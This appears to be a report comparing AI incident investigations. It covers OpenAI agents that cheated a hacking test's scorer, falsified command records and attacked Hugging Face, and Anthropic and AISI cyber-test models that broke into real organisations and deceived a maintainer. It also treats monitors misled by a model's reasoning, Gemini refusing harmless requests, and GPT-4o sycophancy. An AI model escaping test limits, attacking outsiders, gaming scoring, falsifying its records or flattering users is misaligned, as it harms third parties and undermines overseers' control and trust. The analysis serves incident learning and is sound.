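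In May, few people would have guessed that a note about a missing file would lead to an attack on another company. By 7 July, however, the excuse that the risk was clear only in hindsight is weak. Agents in this test had been getting past their restrictions. Even for someone who didn't foresee the attack on Hugging Face, that was a specific enough problem to suggest a precaution, such as keeping the test off until someone was monitoring the agents' reasoning.

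### Causes and corrective actions

OpenAI groups its corrective actions under security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The table lists them beside the causes, with grades that follow the Veterans Affairs hierarchy. Untested retraining is marked as unproven.

| Cause | Promised action | Strength | State on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown software flaws | Stronger sandboxes and two independent layers of network isolation | Strong | Partly built; OpenAI had removed the software service from this environment |
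| Impossible tasks | Reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Unproven | Expanding |
| Persistence | Train models to stay within their permissions during long tasks | Unproven | In development |
| Messages between agents | Isolate shared services; train models to distrust unauthorised instructions | Strong for isolation, unproven for training | Isolation partly built; training in development |
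| Rewards for out-of-bounds behaviour | Detect and discourage it during training; set thresholds for stepping in | Unproven | Expanding |
| Safeguards missing from internal tests | Monitor chains of thought and alert staff | Intermediate | Required for tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Slow response to warnings | Rules on when to escalate, who responds and who can stop a run | Weak, unless stopping becomes automatic | Rules in development; alerts in use |

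The strongest actions address how the agents got out. They should come first because they would still help if the next model were just as prone to cheating. The actions aimed at the tendency to cheat are mostly more training, and OpenAI gives no results yet to show that it works. Neither document includes a promise to remove the 198 unsolved tasks, although that would be easy and wouldn't depend on how well a model had learned to give up. OpenAI also doesn't promise to limit reasoning budgets. It may have good reasons that it doesn't state, since a test without very hard tasks or long attempts could underestimate what a model can do.

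The new rule for the most severe alerts is better than its grade suggests. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the alert was genuine, but staff let the run continue because they didn't think it needed to stop. The new rule would have required them to pause it, if the system had rated the alert that severe. The rule still relies on people to carry it out, and OpenAI is working on automatic shutdowns for when nobody responds.

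OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But for its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, this incident is an easier test for it than a kind of misbehaviour the monitors' designers hadn't studied.

METR's findings raise another doubt about monitoring. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, agents had falsified the record of what one of their commands did, though the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if METR received different logs, but OpenAI should explain the difference, since it plans to rely on the logs its monitors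 see. More reassuringly, METR found no sign that agents had tried to disguise their chains of thought.

The technical report also leaves unclear how much OpenAI has finished. Under the heading "Changes made", it lists tools that OpenAI "is developing" and a protocol that "will" define who responds to misalignment. By late August, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym, locked away the research model and paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, while other research was slowly resuming under the new controls.

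### Decisions left to a separate review

OpenAI's published account examines its agents much more thoroughly than its own decisions. The technical report includes a minute-by-minute timeline of the agents' actions and charts of how their behaviour changed during training. It covers the 27 June decision in one sentence and gives no reason for it. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July, why the team's observations in May didn't reach the right people, or why it ran a hacking test on a new and unusually persistent model without monitoring its chain of thought.

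OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, separately from the report. Its own blog post counts the poor response as a contributing cause, but the company is already writing new escalation rules without having published an explanation of why the old arrangements failed. Clearer rules should help if staff in June didn't know they could stop a run, but may change very little if staff knew and felt under pressure to finish the tests.

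A blameless review could have explained, without naming the on-call staff, why they thought it was reasonable to continue. Leaving out that explanation protects the staff from blame, but it also protects whoever set their instructions and deadlines, and it prevents other companies from learning from the decision.

### A different motive

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In the technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but METR and Redwood concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

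Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and looked to Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's version of the scorer in fact checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody.

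The OpenAI blog post includes this part of the story, although it still calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident. The two motives often overlapped. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had several reasons. The model classified the main reason as seeking information about the scorer for about 60 agents, and seeking solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, so the exact split is uncertain.

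The difference matters for prevention. Imagine two students who break into a teacher's office. One wants the answers to tomorrow's exam. The other already has the answers, but has heard that the teacher gives marks for working, and wants to see the marking scheme. Locking up the answers would stop only the first student. METR didn't propose fixes, but its figures suggest which ones would suit each motive:

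| Reason found in the agents' reasoning | Agents out of 100 | A fix that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 | Explain the scoring; give credit for reporting an impossible task |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 | Use unpublished tasks and keep solutions out of reach |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | Restrict what each agent can reach |
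| Carrying out work that another agent had assigned | 25 | Train agents to reject unauthorised instructions |
| Helping other agents | 21 | Keep the agents apart |

If OpenAI had only hidden the solutions, most of these agents would still have had a reason to attack. If OpenAI had told the agents that the scorer checked only the flag, many might have submitted their flags and stopped. They would still have cheated and given OpenAI a misleading test result, but they might have left Hugging Face alone. Giving credit for an honest report that a task is impossible seems better, because it removes a reason to cheat as well as a reason to attack. OpenAI's plan to reward safe stopping is close to this.

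Investigators could test these ideas by resampling, telling one group of agents how the scoring works and leaving another to guess. But OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, which 95% of the agents ran on, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but while it lasts, nobody can run the most informative experiment on that model.

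Better instructions alone might not have prevented the attack, because METR found that agents often recognised it was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part or opposed particular tactics. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This was misalignment rather than a mistake under the definition in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, because the agents knew they were going against what their users intended.

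### The terms of the outside investigation

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The terms limited the investigation in several ways:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. This excluded the first signs in May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own research systems.
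- The researchers agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents might have done something worse, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its fixes.
- They couldn't run the research model, and had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, and the researchers paraphrased the rest. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

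Because of the second limit, METR couldn't assess whether OpenAI's planned changes would deal with the causes, which is one of the questions in METR's general proposal. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it can't vouch for the company's account of its corrective actions.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers are unusually frank about the pressure this created. They write that they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings. The admission makes the report more trustworthy in one way, since readers know about the pressure, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been harsher without it.

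Time was also a problem because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

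### Was the inquiry too narrow?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers but argue that three people with six days couldn't properly investigate something this large. They also object to letting the company that built the model decide who investigates and what they see, even if it had good reasons for each limit it set. Aviation avoids this problem by giving the investigation to a body that doesn't need the airline's goodwill.

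The investigation itself is good evidence for giving investigators wider access. The researchers originally had two days. After their second visit, they realised that their roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. On the third visit, they received a nearly complete set for the dates in question. They discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, and pieced together how the agents' large joint projects had developed. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a much less accurate account. Access to the months and questions that remained out of bounds could easily lead to more surprises.

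The same history also counts in OpenAI's favor. The company invited the researchers back twice when they pointed out gaps, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let them question nine OpenAI researchers while its own inquiry was still under way. It told METR that collecting all the data METR had asked for in an earlier, broader request would take much longer. METR had suggested publishing narrower findings first, and it calls this investigation an excellent precedent.

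OpenAI also had a reason to control what became public, since it needed to protect trade secrets, but it published a substantial report fairly quickly. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted its promise to publish a technical report once the review was complete, and the report came out 33 days later. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the review.

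These are good reasons for a narrow first report, but weaker ones for leaving the rest to OpenAI alone, especially the question of why its staff and leaders responded as they did. Outsiders could study that question mainly by interviewing people and reading internal messages, as accident investigators do, without access to the research model or to secrets about its training.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for "radical transparency", including details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. OpenAI's technical report partly meets the first request, but its action plan deals only with preventing another incident, not with making amends to Hugging Face.

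## Why did Anthropic change its explanation of its own incidents?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that three of them had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributed this mainly to an operational failure, a misconfiguration that had left the models online. Six weeks later, it concluded that the models were also misaligned. The known facts of the three attacks had hardly changed, but Anthropic no longer accepted the models' own accounts of what they had believed.

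### The July explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It found three incidents, all in tests that a company called Irregular had built. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, which was false, and didn't say which systems were off limits.

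- Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs, downloading users' data and deleting records.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, went looking for it online and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

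In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic called these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model in a test. It reasoned that the models had mostly mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, and that this was arguably reasonable given what Anthropic had told them.

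The July report acknowledged failings by the model, Anthropic and Irregular. It quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and conceded that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour. It also listed precautions that Anthropic and Irregular had both missed, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran.

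Citing a "blameless postmortem culture", Anthropic promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That accepts forward-looking responsibility for the whole problem without settling who had failed. This attitude is good for getting repairs started, but it leaves the explanation incomplete. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but none of its three reports explains what each side had misunderstood or whose job it was to check. Other companies could use that information. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which also hacked a real target.

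### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named two alignment problems alongside the operational failure. On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It defined biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness as continuing to pursue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also regretted having made strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

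Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. If that belief explained the attack, evidence against it should have made the attack less likely. Anthropic tested this by resampling. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, researchers added signs that the connection was real. The model then wrote that the environment might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%. But it went outside the test's limits about 45% of the time with or without those signs.

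Only unambiguous evidence made a large difference. When researchers added an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

So Mythos 5 wasn't indifferent to whether its targets were real, but it seems to have needed near certainty that they were before it would stop. That is a bad rule when other people bear the risk. An actor who fires a stage gun at a colleague without checking it is reckless, even if he sincerely believes it isn't loaded. Similarly, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was online.

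The evidence of biased reasoning is more mixed. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. Anthropic treats this gap as bias, but some of it may come from Anthropic's false instruction that there was no internet. That instruction gave the original model a reason to think a convincing website was fake, while the copies saw the output without the preceding context. The copies also had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model did not have to mention the matter.

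In a different experiment, researchers paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By its 250th action, that had fallen to about 15%, even though signs of a real internet had accumulated. The false instruction was there throughout, so it can't account for the fall.

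Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations and found hints of doubts that the model hadn't expressed. It considers the results inconclusive because one of the tools can produce made-up explanations.

### Two models with different faults

The other models also ignored evidence, but not the same evidence.

| Model | What it mostly took its target to be | What made little difference | What stopped it |
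|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Signs that the connection was real | A flat statement that the system was real |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A record showing that the business was years old | An instruction that access was prohibited |
| Internal research model | Part of a simulation, until near the end | A real company's name, in most reruns | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |

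Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but acted on the assumption that it had permission. It interacted with the company's site in about 69% of reruns, and in about 67% when researchers added the business record. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, with nearly all of those interactions limited to reading pages or data, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it usually answered yes, but when they asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. A prompt listing off-limits systems might well have prevented this incident.

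Anthropic reported in July that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped by itself after identifying the target as real, and found this somewhat encouraging. But when researchers reran the model from that same moment, it stopped within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop may therefore have been luck, although the model might have stopped later in some of the reruns.

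However, this model readily gave up when told it could. Researchers reran the task from the point where the model lost its target, adding an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it explained why. It quit within four turns in every rerun.

In a fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. A fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from quitting, then and on seven later attempts. Between attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine and harvested credentials. Here too, a working exit might have prevented this, but being unable to quit doesn't explain why the model attacked somebody else. Anthropic found that it had never questioned whether it was authorised to do so.

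### How the fixes changed

Anthropic's first priority was to close the connection. By 31 August, it had paused its cybersecurity tests, built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, and restarted testing. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each one.
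- Check that the task is solvable.
- Tell the model what is in and out of bounds.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The boundaries have to be written as instructions rather than descriptions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the description "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat the real internet as fake.

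Isolation and automatic blocking are strong corrective actions, and on their own they would probably have prevented all four incidents. Instructions are less reliable. In September, Anthropic found that reminding Mythos 5 of its limits stopped it in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns had passed. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. However, researchers gave these reminders when the model was already close to doing harm. The August advice could still help if an instruction at the start keeps the model from heading toward harm.

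The new diagnosis also exposed a flaw in reviewing more transcripts, a remedy that had sounded sensible in July. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic would have had little reason to run that comparison if it had still accepted Mythos 5's account of its beliefs.

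Anthropic's other remedies in September targeted the model. It added tests whose only solution is out of bounds. It also promised to keep repairing or removing training environments that reward cheating, and to expand its alignment training, partly by giving the model some impossible tasks and rewarding it for stopping.

Some of the repairs predate the incidents. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, much the same mistake as the clinic's on-call worker made. In response, Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

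### Whether newer models behave better

To see how far the problem went beyond four incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of this summer's attacks and ran several models through them.

| Simulated scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in a hacking test with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to break out of a sandbox during ordinary technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
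| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A severely harmful act could be faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. The two newer models did these things much less often, but their rate of roughly 30% is still concerning.

Anthropic advises caution about the exact numbers. Another model ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Whenever a model did severe harm in the hacking test, it had first written that the systems or people were fake, which was true in these simulations.

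That last caveat is a weaker excuse than it seems, because Mythos 5 had said the same about real systems and been wrong. The ranking of models is also less certain than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart shows an older model, Sonnet 4.6, doing so in 70% of runs.

### The training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. It did find milder forms, such as a model arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. If training had been steadily rewarding this reasoning, these milder forms should have become more common as training went on, but they didn't.

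The most informative finding is that people at Anthropic chose between two trained versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included a few early exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as an impossible task that rewarded the model only if it accepted failure. Training for the second left these out and also penalised unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, staff found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

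Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a broader set of exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for its own training explanation, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the result. But it doesn't show that the omitted exercises would have prevented the incident. The experiment used more exercises than Anthropic had originally left out, and measured behaviour in simulated scenarios. The penalty for asking questions may also have contributed, since a model that has learned not to bother people is presumably less likely to ask whether a target is in bounds.

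To test the link between reward hacking and attacks, Anthropic also trained a version of Opus 4.8 on faulty environments that rewarded cheating. That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while no ordinary Claude model did so. This gives Anthropic a good reason to repair such environments, whether or not they caused the July incidents.

### The British institute's account

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into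 accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

In this case AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, and nobody had misconfigured the network. AISI accepts several failings of its own. It had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. It hadn't told the models to keep away from outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI doesn't use the faulty prompt as an excuse, because models also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

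AISI was more careful than Anthropic about the model's beliefs. In August, it wrote that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, so it had no claim to withdraw later. AISI published an update on its security changes on 1 October but didn't report on the model's alignment until 23 October.

For that report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the attack in simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it then attacked in every rerun. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3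 of 25 reruns.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fake. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Other models did this too, but less often.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked after acknowledging, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected someone was testing its alignment.

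AISI's incident is evidence about Anthropic's own incidents because all seven models had open internet access and no live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These differences are hard to attribute to the setup alone. However, the nine runs weren't independent, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

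In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence in the four incidents it examined. That reassurance does not extend to AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic now considers the model's behaviour in the test severe.

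### The model and the people behind it

Anthropic also replayed its incidents with other models, which is close to Reason's substitution test. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it held back on the next turn only about 23% of the time, while the other models held back between 53% and 100% of the time. Mythos 5 clearly did worse, though the comparison is rough because the other models were continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had written.

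When a person fails the test, Reason's next step is to ask whether poor training explains the error. A model's error is hard to explain by anything other than its training, instructions and surroundings. So even if a model can't be blamed, naming it as a cause can lead investigators back to the people who trained it, as it did here. If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, it would have had much less reason to look into Mythos 5's training, and the public might never have learned that the company chose the more usable version over the one with more alignment training.

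Calling a model "biased" or "reckless" risks leading investigators to look only at the model. These words describe faults of character, and they make it easy to forget that people trained Mythos 5 and connected it to the internet. Anthropic looks further and explains why staff preferred the second version of Mythos 5, but it doesn't say who made the decision, whether anyone objected, or whether the release schedule played a part.

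AISI published its own failings before it studied the model's, which offers some protection. AISI (2026) also says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, so a finding of misalignment doesn't excuse a weak safeguard. But AISI can't examine Anthropic's training, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge they would need detailed information about it to explain why Mythos 5's answers and actions differed.

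METR has better access because Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR and Redwood's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR. Because it can interview staff, METR can ask who was supposed to check the connection and who decided that the safer version of Mythos 5 wasn't worth the inconvenience.

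## What do other AI incident reports name as the cause?

Few companies have examined an AI incident as closely as Anthropic examined its own break-ins. More often, a company publishes a blog post or a few paragraphs on social media within days, and that remains its official explanation. These accounts can be compared by asking five questions about each: what cause the company names, whom or what that cause points to, how far back the explanation goes, what will change, and whether the people who were harmed get anything.

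### Tay and Gemini

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. In a blog post called *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Microsoft vice president Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users, but he also called Microsoft's failure to prepare for this kind of attack a critical oversight and accepted full responsibility. Microsoft had prepared for other kinds of abuse, so it had foreseen the general problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that the post promised improvement without explaining what Microsoft would do differently.

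Google gave a more specific explanation after its Gemini chatbot generated images of racially diverse Nazis. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range would be wrong, such as historical scenes. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google apologised, paused Gemini's images of people and promised extensive testing before restoring them.

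If extensive testing would have caught the problem, as that promise suggests, Google presumably hadn't done enough of it before launching the feature three weeks earlier. Raghavan didn't name this as a cause. He explained what was wrong with the tuning but not why nobody noticed.

### Rewarding flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

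OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed an update that had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail and added that people had made a bad decision.

OpenAI trains its models with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

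This could happen even if each change looked safe. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9.

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Moving 20% of the weight to users' ratings does no obvious harm, but moving another 20% makes flattery the better strategy, and training will then strengthen it. Engineers who tested each change separately would have approved both. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and the changes in this update had each looked beneficial.

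OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch. The usual test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers, who talk to a new model and judge how it behaves, said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and now says "this was the wrong call".

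Companies seldom trace an incident back to the decision to launch. The added signal may explain why the model flattered people, and the missing test explains why the numbers looked good, but only the launch decision explains why OpenAI didn't act on the warning it had. Still, OpenAI writes "we" throughout and doesn't say who made the decision or whether anyone felt pressure to launch on time.

The testers' warning is also easier to take seriously now than it was in April. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that models often seem odd and that OpenAI had hundreds of other signals to weigh, so relying on testers' impressions "feels risky". As with the clinic's dismissed alert, it matters how many earlier warnings had been false, but OpenAI doesn't give that number.

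OpenAI changed its launch rules. Previously, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Now problems with a model's own behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can also block a launch, even if the only evidence is the testers' judgement. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let volunteers try some models early.

A test that stops a sycophantic model from launching is a fairly strong corrective action. Giving more weight to testers' unease is weaker, because someone has to remember to do it when the other results look good. OpenAI doesn't say whether it stopped using the thumbs-up signal. The rules apply only to launches, so they wouldn't have covered the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year later. OpenAI offered nothing to users who had already followed the model's advice, though it acknowledged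 that many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal matters.

### Grok and the unauthorised change

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has explained failures of its Grok chatbot so many times that it is possible to check whether its fixes worked. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for changing Grok's prompt, its standing instructions, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture.

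On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI then announced that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt and that someone had got round its review process. According to VentureBeat, which published the statement, xAI promised to:

- publish Grok's prompts, so that anyone could inspect changes to them
- add checks to ensure that employees couldn't change a prompt without review
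- set up a team to respond to bad answers at any hour

xAI's statement leaves out who made the change, what they wanted and how they avoided the review. Even the phrase "rogue employee", which many people remember from this incident, isn't in it. Grok used the phrase when a user asked whether it was in trouble, and Grok presumably knew no more about the investigation than anyone else.

An employee who knowingly bypasses a workable review may well deserve blame under Reason's questions. But within three months, two different people had made unapproved changes to what millions of people read, so the review was too easy to avoid. Blaming the employee's background in February hadn't changed that. The May promises were better because two of them were to change the system.

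In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI apologised and blamed its own code. An update on 7 July had accidentally revived old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI reports that it found the lines responsible by running tests with parts of the instructions removed. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so Grok joined in when a conversation was full of hate speech. xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it. xAI's account, much of which is quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), is more useful than the one from May because other developers can learn from it.

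Another possible cause was xAI's deliberate instruction to Grok, over the 4 July weekend, not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The Decoder reports that the New York Times used xAI's past prompts to recreate older versions of Grok and asked each one 41 political questions. In one case, a user had complained in June that Grok was too progressive about political violence, and Musk promised to fix it. By 6 July the new instruction was in place, and Grok's answer to a question on that subject had changed.

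The two explanations are compatible, since the old instructions and the new one could both have contributed. But different people would be responsible under each. Nobody meant to revive the old instructions, while someone at xAI chose the new one, apparently after complaints from the company's owner. xAI's apology covers only the accidental revival. In the passages Engadget quotes, xAI doesn't say how often Grok misbehaved with each instruction removed, or whether it tested the new one.

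Outsiders could investigate this because xAI had kept its promise to publish its prompts. Without the published prompts, xAI's account would have been the only evidence available. Publishing them prevented nothing by itself, but it may be the most valuable fix in the series.

Whether the failures recurred depends on how narrowly one defines them. xAI hasn't publicly attributed any later incident to an employee who avoided review, so the new checks may have worked. But Grok has gone on producing harmful material in other ways:

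- A few days after the apology, xAI explained two problems with its new model, Grok 4. Asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt again, according to Willison (2025).
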